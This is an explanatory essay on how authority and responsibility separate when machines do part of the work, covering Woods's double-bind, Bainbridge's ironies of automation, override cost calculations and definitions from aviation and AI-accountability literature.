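# Authority and responsibility in automated systems: the definitions, the double-bind and the evidence

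## What authority and responsibility mean when a machine does part of the work

Engineers who study automation define authority as having the resources to perform a function, including whatever a person needs to judge the work and step in. Responsibility means being accountable to an organisation or the law for the outcome. A mechanic who repairs a brake by hand has both. When a machine does part of the work, authority and responsibility can separate, with the machine performing the function and a person accountable for the outcome. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with technical systems, were writing about this problem by the 1980s, and lawyers, philosophers and designers of AI systems have since taken it up.

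An airliner's descent is an everyday case, described in detail in Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report of a 2006–2010 Georgia Tech project for NASA. The pilots enter the arrival route into the flight management system, a computer that stores the route as a series of waypoints, some with an altitude or speed limit. The computer calculates the best point to start down. Once an air traffic controller has cleared the aircraft to a lower altitude, a pilot sets that altitude on a panel, and the autopilot and autothrottle follow the computer's targets with the engines at idle. If a headwind slows the aircraft to 15 knots below the planned speed, the autothrottle increases thrust without anyone touching a lever.

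A tailwind is harder to handle. The aircraft drifts above its planned path, so the autopilot lowers the nose and the speed builds. At 10 knots over the planned speed, the display shows "DRAG REQUIRED". A pilot then has to extend the speed brakes, because no automatic system in Johnson's account can do it. If the aircraft is still more than 400 feet off the path, the autopilot switches to a mode that holds the target speed and ignores the altitude limits. The pilots must then tell the controller that they cannot comply.

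*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US rule published in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. The rule makes no exception for when the autopilot is flying. "Authority" here means a legal power to decide, which extends to breaking other rules. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in the same part of the code as far as the emergency requires. Whether the pilot also has the information and time to use that power depends on the cockpit and how its designers divided the work between pilot and automation.

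### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the design decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. It can be fixed in advance or change during operation as people and machines become more or less available. Johnson compares four allocations for the same descent.

| Allocation | Who receives the controller's instructions | Who manages the lateral path | Who manages the vertical path |
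| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly automated (not yet in service when Johnson wrote) | The computer, by data link | The computer | The computer |
| Mostly automated | The pilots, who program them in | The computer | The computer |
| Mixed | The pilots | The computer | The pilots |
| Mostly manual | The pilots | The pilots | The pilots |

Even in the "mostly manual" case, the autopilot and autothrottle move the controls, and the pilots only set the targets. In all four cases, the pilots operate the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes, and they also monitor. Monitoring means watching the machine and its surroundings for signs of a problem, such as the computer holding the wrong arrival route or the aircraft being on course to miss an altitude limit. Johnson calls these functions implicit, meaning that pilots are expected to perform them even though they are not listed among their assigned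 tasks.

One reason is how designers have often decided what to automate. An early guide, the "Fitts list" that Chapanis and colleagues compiled in 1951, sets out what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement, recognising patterns) and what machines do better (responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, handling many operations at once). A designer can read the list as advice to automate whatever a machine can do, which leaves people with the rest, including checking the machine. Johnson objects that the list compares capabilities without considering who is ultimately responsible for the outcome.

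The pilots' part in the automated descent is supervisory control. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes this as a person setting high-level goals, monitoring the system and intervening only if necessary, and distinguishes it from shared control, where person and computer jointly produce each decision or control action. Much of the early research on supervisory control concerned remote manipulators. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* (Brooks and Sheridan) describes one called SUPERMAN, whose operator handled the unpredictable portions of a task and supervised the computer as it carried out the well-defined subtasks.

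Supervision would mean little without override, which is a person's act of rejecting, stopping or replacing what the machine proposes or does. A pilot overrides the autopilot by disconnecting it and flying by hand. Extending the speed brakes when the display shows that more drag is needed is not an override, because it helps the machine complete its plan. In the limiting case, the highly automated allocation, the controller's instructions go straight to the computer, so the pilots no longer enter the goals and their share of the path management is reduced to monitoring and override.

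### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe how much a machine does by its level of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels and goes back to a 1978 review, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 3 the computer suggests an option, which the person need not follow. At level 6 it selects an action, informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, and acts unless they do. At level 7 it does the whole job and tells the person afterwards. At levels 8 to 10 it also acts without asking, and these levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person. At level 10 the computer determines both whether to do the job and whether to report it.

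The scale describes who acts but not who is responsible, and neither can be inferred from the other. Two employers could both use a level 6 machine with a worker who can veto its actions, yet one might discipline the worker for every missed error while the other takes responsibility for every error itself. Conversely, the machine's share of the flying can change within a single descent while the pilot in command's legal responsibility stays the same.

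This limit comes from the scale's purpose more than from a mistake in it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered their later version of the scale as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. They also split a task into four successive functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. The split matters for anyone who has to answer for a decision, because a person may approve every action and still depend on the machine for everything they know about the situation. A single number for the whole task would not show that dependence. Douer and Meyer point to cases in which someone must decide exclusively on automated input that they cannot evaluate independently.

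### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is used more loosely than "authority". In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, he maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and the courts found him responsible. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, where capacity means the mental ability to understand and control one's conduct. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) assume that people have this ability and distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, a list that suits machines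 better.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the pilots' duty to watch the vertical path during the descent. Porter and colleagues propose that a reasonable assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's capabilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. By these criteria, it is unreasonable to expect a driver to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, because that is not achievable.

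Causal responsibility means having been a cause of what happened. If an aircraft crosses a waypoint too high, the tailwind and the late use of speed brakes may both be causally responsible. Porter and colleagues use what lawyers call the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The test does not rank causes, so it cannot by itself show how much a person contributed.

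Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment, compensation or another legal sanction. An airline that must pay for an injury its pilot negligently caused is legally responsible. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. A pilot who reads a warning and ignores it for no good reason deserves blame, but a pilot whose display failed without any sign probably does not. The two pilots differ because moral responsibility, according to Porter and colleagues, requires that a person caused the event, could in practice have done otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the consequences.

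Sources differ on how the legal and causal senses of responsibility connect. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses to safety-critical AI, notes that a person or firm can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Deborah Johnson describes strict liability in similar terms. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Porter and colleagues focus on negligence, where the claimant must show that a breach of duty caused the harm, and even in the employer's case somebody's wrong caused it. The legal and causal senses are still distinct, since the party who pays need not be the party who caused the harm.

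Only part of this scheme applies to machines. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties, since no legal system treats it as a person and most philosophers do not regard it as a moral agent. A designer can therefore give a machine a task but not the liability for it, which has to fall on a person or institution, or on nobody.

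From here on, "responsibility" without an adjective means being held accountable for an outcome by an organisation or the law. Other senses keep their adjectives, because writers use the term differently. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, cites a declaration that places the question of who is accountable under moral responsibility. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can demand an explanation and evaluate it. This description raises the questions of who owes the explanation, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. Under the US flight rule, for example, a pilot who departs from a rule in an emergency must, on request, send a written report to the Administrator (the head of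 the Federal Aviation Administration).

### When the means move and the accountability stays

What happens when accountability stays with a person after the means of control have moved to a machine?

Some separation of authority and responsibility is normal. A manager who delegates a task still answers for the result, and organisations could hardly work otherwise. Johnson makes the same point about teams, but adds that the comparison is weaker when the delegate is a machine. A human subordinate has obligations, usually has some motive to meet them, and will keep trying in unfamiliar circumstances. Automation has no such motive and may not function properly outside the conditions it was designed for. The person in charge therefore has more need to oversee the work, and the outcome depends on whether they can.

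That ability has several components. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software agents that write code, lists four requirements for anyone in an accountable role: authority to halt the action (here meaning only permission), access to the relevant state of the system, tools to change it, and time to intervene. If one is missing, "responsibility has followed proximity rather than control". In the descent, the federal rule provides the permission, the displays provide access to the aircraft's state, and the speed brakes and control panel are the tools. The time available depends on the wind and on how soon a pilot notices the drift.

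Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's role may exceed their influence on the outcome. First, the person may lack the power to act. The engineer David Woods described one form of this in 1985 as the responsibility-authority double-bind, in which someone answers for an outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers. Second, the person may have the power to act, but the system is too opaque for them to use it well. Third, even someone free to override every decision may, by chance, have little effect on the outcome because of how the machine and its environment behave. A high volume of decisions can also limit a person's influence. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes organisations in which AI agents produce decisions faster than the people who must individually approve them can check. Those people keep their formal authority but cannot verify every decision.

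Some of the evidence comes from models and simulations, which can show what a given allocation implies, such as how much monitoring it creates, but only under their assumptions. Douer and Meyer's model, for example, assumes full knowledge of how the person and the machine perform. Experiments can isolate what makes an operator override a machine, or an observer blame the operator, but the stakes are usually well below those of a real accident. Field studies, accident investigations and court records deal with real work and real sanctions, but the investigations and court records start from things that went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same arrangement works without trouble. Laws and design methods show what is required or recommended, but whether they give an operator any more control has to be checked in use.

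## Woods's 1985 argument: the person who can only accept or reject

In the early 1980s, AI researchers were building expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge and use it to diagnose a fault or recommend a treatment. Woods, who worked at a Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, argued in *Cognitive Technologies* (*AI Magazine*, 1985) that builders should judge these programs by how well the person and the program performed together, as a "joint cognitive system", rather than by whether the program's answers were usually correct. He thought that even when a program gave good answers, the pair could do no better than the program alone, or even worse.

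### The computer consultant

The argument starts from a hypothetical computer consultant that solves problems on its own. Suppose a doctor uses one to choose an antibiotic. The doctor starts the session, and the program determines which data the doctor has to supply. It then outputs a recommended drug, or several options ranked by likelihood. If the program offers explanations, the doctor can ask for one, but it is usually a justification of the answer. The doctor then acts on the recommendation or overrides it.

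This arrangement leaves the person to gather data for the program and filter out its bad answers. Woods observes that the user becomes the interface between the machine and its environment, whereas designers normally think of an interface as connecting the user to the machine. He quotes two developers who suggested in 1983 that physicians should be able to enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. The aim was to make physicians more willing to accept the program's answers.

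Woods thought a user's refusal to accept a program's answers was very often a symptom of a design fault, such as leaving the machine in control of the whole exchange. Builders of the time tended to treat such refusals as a separate problem with the user.

Even the program's answer can be unclear. It might list three infections with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Woods points out that the methods behind such scores usually justified only their order, not the even spacing between them. A less likely infection may also need treating first if it is much more dangerous. The doctor has to settle these questions before there is a definite answer to accept or reject.

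### How the double-bind arises

The person remains responsible for the outcome and, Woods writes, has the authority "in principle" to override the machine. Authority here means permission, in the sense that nobody forbids the doctor to reject the drug. But the program has chosen the questions and worked out the answer, so the doctor may have no diagnosis of their own to put in its place. In practice, they can only accept or reject the output.

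Woods predicts that some people in this position may always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to consider it unreliable. Others may leave the decision to the machine and never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Either way, the person no longer separates the machine's correct answers from its wrong ones.

This is a bind because either choice can be held against the person afterwards. A doctor can be blamed for overriding a correct recommendation or for accepting a wrong one.

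Woods contrasts this with referring a problem to a human specialist. People who do so generally hand over authority and responsibility together, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. With the computer consultant, the machine takes over solving the problem but the person remains responsible.

The person must also be able to recognise a bad answer. Woods suggests that an answer may look odd for that type of problem, or the user may know from experience that the machine tends to fail in that situation. He adds that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Filtering seems to take some expertise, and people build expertise by solving problems themselves, which the machine now does for them.

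Good explanations might help, but commercial developers had reasons to withhold them. Woods had heard some developers worry that a series of explanations, each listing the rules that led to an answer, would help competitors copy the product. Others feared that users who learned to diagnose faults from the explanations would leave and compete with the company.

### What Woods had to go on

Woods ran no experiment on the double-bind. His evidence that it already existed is one sentence citing two earlier works.

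One of Woods's sources is a 1976 report published by the Dutch steel company Hoogovens and the British Steel Corporation. It covers the human factors of Hoogovens's No. 2 hot strip mill, which rolled heated steel into long, thin strip. According to Woods, the double-bind appears when a plant automates more of its control without addressing the operator's new role as a supervisor of automated equipment. He cites the report for this, for the point that performance can suffer when the machine controls the interaction, and for the question of how operators keep the skill to take over when automation fails.

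The other is a chapter by Fitter and Sime, "Responsibility and shared decision making", in a 1980 book on human interaction with computers. Woods cites it as evidence that the double-bind occurs with non-AI decision aids that offer solutions. If so, the problem comes from how person and machine divide the work, and any program that outputs a finished answer could cause it.

Woods does not describe the methods of either study or give any figures from them. He also does not say whether the participants rejected everything, accepted everything or did something in between. The two citations support the claim that others had noticed the problem in very different settings, but they do not show how common it was.

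A third piece of evidence is an anecdote about software for laying out integrated circuits, from a 1984 book chapter that Woods quotes. An experienced designer had to let the program do the whole job or do it all by hand. If the program left five wires unconnected, the designer had to fix them. The designer had full permission to change the layout but did not know why the program had placed the other parts where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

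The consultant is also hypothetical, and Woods leaves readers to judge how closely it resembles the real systems of the time. He says that developers had built expert systems on this pattern and that there was considerable commercial pressure to build more. His conclusions apply to a real system only as far as it shares the features he describes, especially giving the user a finished answer that the user had little part in producing.

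### Bainbridge's impossible task

Two years earlier, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had found a similar problem in industrial control rooms. Designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". A computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgement either.

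*The ironies of human factors* (2024) restates the point but adds cost as a reason to automate: designers do so because the machine is more reliable "or cheaper". If it is only cheaper, the operator may still know enough to catch its mistakes, given enough time and information. The task is impossible in Bainbridge's sense only when the operator doesn't know enough to assess the machine's decisions.

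The two papers describe slightly different jobs. Bainbridge's operator watches an automatic process and has to take over when something goes wrong, whereas Woods's user receives one proposed answer at a time. In both jobs, the person is responsible for work they are poorly placed to judge. Bainbridge describes monitoring as a "very boring but very responsible" job that gives the operator no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that responsibility requires.

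Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be there on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This looks like the first of Woods's two outcomes, in which people reject the machine altogether. But Bainbridge tells the story to show how much skill matters to workers and their status, and the operators may simply have preferred to do the work themselves.

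### When overriding is worth the risk

A short calculation shows how one machine could produce both of Woods's outcomes. It is an illustration and does not come from his paper.

Suppose the machine is wrong with probability p. Accepting a wrong answer costs A, and overriding a correct one costs B. The other two outcomes, accepting a correct answer and overriding a wrong one, cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is then p × A, and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − p) × B. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

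(1 − p) × B < p × A, or equivalently p > B / (A + B).

If A is 1 and B is 20, the threshold is 20/21, so the person should override only if the machine is more than about 95% likely to be wrong. If A is 20 and B is 1, the threshold falls to 1/21, so the person should override if the machine is more than about 5% likely to be wrong.

If the machine is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and the person cannot tell which 10, every case seems to have the same 10% chance of error, so the same choice has the lower expected loss every time. With the first set of losses the person accepts all 100 answers, and with the second they reject all 100, even though the machine is equally accurate under both.

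The person weighs the consequences they expect to face themselves, which may not match the harm done. A wrong override and a wrong acceptance might harm patients equally. But if a hospital disciplines doctors for wrong overrides and excuses wrong acceptances because the doctors followed the computer, its doctors have a reason to accept almost everything the computer recommends.

A person who can check answers has a third option, which is to check each one before deciding whether to accept it. Suppose a quick test flags 9 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 9 of the 90 correct ones. Half of the flagged answers are then wrong, compared with 1 of the 82 unflagged answers. The table gives the total cost of mistakes over 100 cases, excluding the cost of the test.

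| Costs | Accept everything | Override everything | Override only flagged answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong acceptance 1, wrong override 20 | 10 | 1,800 | 181 |
| Wrong acceptance 20, wrong override 1 | 200 | 90 | 29 |

When wrong acceptances are the expensive mistake, the test cuts the cost from 90 to 29. It is worth using if running it on all 100 cases costs less than 61.

When wrong overrides are penalised more heavily than wrong acceptances, the same test does not change the person's best choice. A flagged answer is 50% likely to be wrong, far below the 95% threshold for overriding, so accepting everything still carries the lowest expected penalty. This person's behaviour would change only if the test were nearly conclusive or someone reduced the penalty for a wrong override. A better display alone may therefore not be enough to give an operator real authority.

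Woods separates the same two factors in a footnote, where he suggests modelling the person's filtering with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell correct answers from wrong ones. The response criterion is how much evidence they need before accepting or rejecting, given the costs and benefits. In the example, the test improves sensitivity and the costs set the criterion.

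The calculation also implies that the prediction should fail when a person can pick out some of the bad answers and neither wrongly accepting nor wrongly rejecting an answer is far worse than the other. That person has good reason to override selectively. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the assigning when workloads were light, but overrode it much more often when workloads were heavy. The same people apparently did both, so neither habit was fixed. Woods writes of a "great danger", not a certainty, and how people actually choose was tested only in later experiments.

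Users could also work out their own answer and compare it with the machine's. Woods calls this plausible but has two objections. The double-bind remains, since the person still has to choose when the two answers differ. The person and the machine are also doing the same job, when they might be more reliable together if each contributed something different. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether to back up a piece of equipment with another of the same type or a different one.

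Checking the computer also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a study that A. R. Ephrath presented in 1980, in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Giving advice instead of answers

As a remedy, Woods proposes that the machine supply evidence and advice to help the person reach their own decision. He calls this "informative counsel" and gives four examples: a warning that the plan lacks something it requires, a reminder of information that may be relevant, a report of likely consequences or side effects, and a reminder of what has to happen once the plan is carried out.

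The doctor choosing an antibiotic would instead propose a drug first. The program might then warn that the dose depends on a kidney test nobody has ordered, point out an old note about an allergy, report an interaction with another medicine and remind the doctor to schedule a follow-up blood test. If the doctor disagrees with any of this, they still have a treatment plan, whereas rejecting the consultant's answer would have left them without one. They also have specific facts to check, which is easier than judging a whole recommendation.

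Woods describes two ways to build such a system. One is a program that critiques the user's plan, and he cites ATTENDING, a 1983 system that did this for physicians. The other puts the knowledge into a graphic display that shows the user the state of the problem and what matters for their goals. In both, the person is in charge and the machine's role is closer to a staff member's.

Woods supports his argument partly with Alty and Coombs's studies, published in 1980, of the face-to-face help that university computer users received. By his summary, the adviser controlled the unsatisfactory sessions. They asked for specific information, thought it over and offered a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. This usually solved some problem, but often not the one the user had. In the more successful sessions, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the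 problem was.

The resemblance to the computer consultant is close, but in the successful sessions Woods describes, the user was already experienced with computers and had a task of their own. Their knowledge may have helped as much as the shared control did. Woods would probably not see this as a problem, because he thinks designers are almost always wrong to assume that users are incompetent. In his view, the person and the machine usually have partial and overlapping expertise. But a novice with no plan to critique might get less from the same advice.

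Woods also draws on mathematical models he developed with Robert Sorkin of two decision makers in series. An automatic monitor raises an alert, and a person combines the alert with their own analysis of the data to decide what to do. In these models, the pair can perform much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raises an alert, how busy the person is and how they divide their attention. The alert is more useful as evidence than as a verdict to accept or reject. Its value drops quickly if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting an event, even if the monitor is a sensitive detector by itself.

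These models support treating the output as evidence. They do not show that a program that offers warnings and reminders would outperform one that offers solutions, and Woods reports no direct comparison of the two. Advice also takes time to read, and it can create a new risk for the person responsible. If a doctor dismisses a warning and the patient is harmed, the record shows that the doctor was warned. An employer who punished doctors for every warning they dismissed would push them back towards accepting whatever the program outputs.

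Bainbridge also points out that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can follow, at a speed the operator can keep up with, even when other methods would be technically more efficient. An organisation that wants meaningful supervision may therefore have to accept a slower or less capable machine.

Neither author recommends keeping a person in charge of every decision. Woods wants designers to start from the problem they need to solve. If people forget steps or are inconsistent, a second system that duplicates their work may be appropriate. If they overlook important data, an aid that directs their attention to it would be better. If the working environment is dangerous, he considers an automated decision system viable.

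Bainbridge also argues that some failures develop too fast for people to control. In a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, some failures develop within seconds and without warning, so an operator has no time to use advice of any kind. The response then has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concludes that no one should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

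## Defining authority as resources and responsibility as accountability

Woods describes a user who has authority "in principle" but lacks the means to use it. In the report for NASA, Johnson includes those means in the definition of authority. Authority describes "who is given the resources to perform a function in operational sense", while responsibility identifies "who will be held accountable in an organizational and legal sense" for the outcome.

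Johnson presents both definitions as general usage, which is more convincing for responsibility than for authority. The US flight rule uses "authority" for a legal power to decide, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* uses it for permission to commit an organisation to something. A pilot could have either kind of authority while looking at a blank display. Johnson's definition of authority is better read as a choice that suits engineers, who can inspect and change the resources available to the person at the controls.

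A few lines later, Johnson uses the word in a broader sense, which matters more for a supervisor. To override a machine, a person needs "the capabilities and the resources to judge and intervene", which is more than they would need to do the task themselves. A pilot might have everything needed to fly a descent by hand but be unable to tell whether the computer has started down at the right point, for instance if the display leaves out the winds the computer assumed.

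Johnson also distinguishes the mismatch from the double-bind. When responsibility and authority don't match, the person has to do a lot of monitoring and searching for information. In the double-bind, which is worse, it is doubtful that the person could override the machine if necessary. A well-equipped pilot watching an autopilot has extra work but is not in a double-bind.

### What counts as a resource

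A supervisor needs information, time, skill and working controls, and a lack of any one can make the others useless.

Information has to reach the person who decides. *Executive Judgement* describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the recommendation. Each step looks competent, but the analyst's caveats may be lost before the briefing reaches the executive. The executive then lacks the grounds to justify the decision, which the paper calls the "formation–authorisation gap". A good explanation from the AI system doesn't close this gap if the briefing leaves it out. The gap may be small even with an opaque system if the executive receives its test results and known limits. This is a theory, and the paper reports no study of how often caveats get lost.

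Time affects which of the other resources a person can use. Johnson draws on Erik Hollnagel's four "cognitive control modes". In the strategic mode, people look ahead and plan. In the tactical mode, they follow familiar rules and routines. In the opportunistic mode, they respond to whatever stands out at the moment, and in the scrambled mode, they choose actions almost at random. Reprogramming a flight management computer is strategic work, so the keypad is much more useful to a pilot with ten quiet minutes than to an equally trained pilot who is busy reacting to events. Johnson cites a study in which a mismatch between the person's mode and the machine's significantly disrupted people's activities, and performance sometimes suffered.

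Skill is harder to provide than a display. An employer can supply it only through training and regular practice, and automation may take away the practice.

Controls are the easiest resource to check. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, point out that a vehicle without a steering wheel severely limits a person's ability to direct it. They add that an automated vehicle can have the same effect by warning the driver only at the last second.

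### How designing around the machine separates authority from responsibility

Johnson traces the mismatch to what the report calls the technology-centred perspective. Designers who take this view read the Fitts list as advice to automate whatever a machine can do. They assume that people are unreliable and inefficient, and that a machine can replace a person at one task without affecting overall performance. This approach assigns each function to a person or a machine without establishing who is accountable for the result.

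By default, a person remains accountable. Johnson makes one exception, for automation proven safe in all foreseeable operating conditions. Otherwise, the person has to keep judging whether the machine is behaving correctly. If they don't know enough to judge, they have to trust it, and without a sound basis for that trust, they often trust it too much or too little. Others then call the misplaced trust "human error", although the design made it likely.

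The exception is narrow. "All foreseeable conditions" is a demanding standard, and even if the machine were proved safe, the pilot would still answer for what it does until a regulator or employer changed the flight rule or employment contract.

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, compare how people assign work to each other with how designers assign it to machines. Someone who gives a colleague a job normally considers whether the colleague can also take responsibility for it. Designers commonly ask only whether a machine can carry out the function in expected conditions. But a person is most likely to need help in unexpected conditions. Feigh and Pritchett note that many autoflight systems are not rated to control an aircraft in an unusual attitude or when ice may have built up on vital sensors. The pilots may have to take over just as the flying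 becomes difficult.

Johnson credits the technology-centred perspective with extending what automation can do and contributing to the highly reliable systems now in use. An airline could reasonably accept some mismatch between authority and responsibility in return for that reliability, as long as it also gives its pilots what they need to supervise the automation.

### How the definitions changed

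Later work from the same research group kept the definition of responsibility almost unchanged but altered the definition of authority. Feigh and Pritchett describe authority as "who is assigned the execution of a function", which no longer includes resources. A year later, *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (IJtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines it as "the requirement for an agent to execute a task". The same paper also treats having authority as being "authorized" to perform an activity, which sounds more like permission than a requirement.

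Suppose a nurse must give a drug by noon, but the cabinet stays locked until a program approves the dose. The nurse has authority under the 2015 definition, because the task is theirs to carry out, but lacks it under Johnson's definition until the cabinet opens. A requirement to do a task is closer to what Porter and colleagues call role responsibility, so in this case "authority" in the 2015 sense is roughly "responsibility" in theirs.

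The change probably began in Johnson's report, whose tables for the simulated descents list an "assignment" of responsibility and authority for each function. An assignment is easy to enter into a model. IJtsma and colleagues used a simulation in which every agent acts immediately and without error, so a shortage of time or skill could not affect performance. The simpler definition is reasonable there, but it misleads a reader who takes "the controller has authority" to mean that a real controller would have the time and information to do the job.

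The meaning of the double-bind also widened. Woods used the term for someone who can only accept or reject a machine's answer. Feigh and Pritchett apply it more generally to situations where people remain responsible for what automation does. IJtsma and colleagues use the term "authority-responsibility mismatch", which they credit to Woods, for any case where one agent may execute a task and another is responsible for its outcome. Their simulated agents are three flight crews and an air traffic controller, so a mismatch can arise between two people with no machine involved.

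Under the wider meaning, every use of an autopilot is a double-bind, including on the many flights when the crew could easily take over. The two meanings also suggest different remedies. Better information, more time or better controls could get Woods's user out of the double-bind, but a mismatch would remain until someone reassigned either the task or the accountability.

The broad concept is still useful early in a design. Before anyone has built a display, an engineer can list the functions that one agent performs and another is accountable for, since each is likely to create monitoring work. To judge whether the responsible person can do that work, the engineer also needs evidence about the resources that person will have.

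### Putting ability, authority and responsibility in order

In a 2012 paper on cooperation between people and machines, Flemisch and colleagues instead define authority as what an actor "is allowed to do or not to do". They classify skills, competence and resources such as time and tools as ability, so most of what Johnson counts as authority is ability in their scheme.

They then put the three in order:

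responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

A person should answer only for what they are allowed to control, mainly because it would be unfair to hold them responsible for anything else. They should be allowed to control only what they are able to control, because it is unwise to put someone in charge of a task they can't do. For example, when a parent and a young child cross a busy road, the child is less able to judge the traffic and so has less say in when to cross, and the parent is responsible if something goes wrong.

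Flemisch and colleagues describe control as a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In one example, the machine can cope only if the person contributes at least 20% of the control, so the designer should not permit a setting in which the person contributes less. They also distinguish the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. For example, a machine might be allowed to suggest that the driver take over, but not to hand over control on its own.

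The ordering works better as a rule about particular tasks than about percentages. People should be responsible only for tasks they are allowed to do, and allowed to do only tasks they can do. A driver who can handle half of the driving and is responsible for only 30% of it satisfies the ordering in percentage terms, but the arrangement is still unfair if that 30% consists of emergency manoeuvres that the driver is too slow to perform.

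The arrangement with Woods's computer consultant fails this test because the doctor is allowed to reject a recommendation but cannot always tell whether it is wrong.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the ordering to AI systems in general and to moral responsibility. Their paper is about "meaningful human control", the idea that people should remain in control of an automated system and so remain morally responsible for what it does. The idea began in debates about autonomous weapons. One of the four properties they propose is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.

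They apply it to an imagined hiring system. Applicants record video interviews, and a program scores them on their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, but receives no explanation of the scores. A manager who merely signs off on the program's recommendations has final authority but not real control. The same is true of a driver who is allowed to take over a fully autonomous car but has lost track of the traffic, or has lost driving skill from lack of practice.

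In one sentence, the paper reverses the ordering and says that authority should not be smaller than ability. This looks like a slip, since the paper says the opposite elsewhere. The reversed rule would give every agent, including a machine, authority over everything it is able to do, which is close to the technology-centred approach that Johnson criticises.

A more serious limitation of the ordering is that it is satisfied when nobody is responsible for anything. It protects operators from blame for things they couldn't control, but does not require anyone else to answer for those things. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that machines can have ability and authority but only people can have responsibility. They therefore want a further rule that traces what the whole system can do, and is allowed to do, back to the responsibilities of particular people, who may be its engineers, designers,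 operators, users or managers.

### Whether a computer can be responsible

Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, assign responsibility to computers and define authority as permission. They state who has the functions, the authority and the responsibility at each of the ten levels of automation, using the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000.

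| Level | What the computer does | Who is responsible, according to Bouzekri and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Offers no help, or lists all the options | The person |
| 3–4 | Narrows the options or suggests one | Shared, if the person picks an option the computer presented |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Shared if the person approves; the person if they refuse |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The computer if there is no veto; the person if there is |
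| 7–10 | Acts by itself | The computer |

They conclude that the levels do not consistently shift functions, authority and responsibility to the machine. At level 7, for instance, the computer always tells the person what it did, while at level 8 the person can ask, so the person has slightly more to do at the higher level.

Their reading of responsibility suits their purpose of identifying the actor at the root of an unwanted outcome. The designer compares what should have happened with what did happen, and looks for an error by the user or a failure of the system. This is causal responsibility, and a computer can be a cause. But they also define responsibility as being accountable for the result of an action, and a computer that has failed cannot be sued or disciplined. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the operator and the designer of the automated system may both be responsible,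 which fits the accountability definition better.

Feigh and Pritchett say that automation cannot take responsibility because it has no sense of responsibility and does not worry about consequences or feel shame. Their conclusion holds for responsibility in the sense of accountability, but a machine's lack of feelings is not the main reason. Courts hold companies liable even though a company does not feel shame. A company has money it can lose and officers who can explain its conduct, and a machine has neither.

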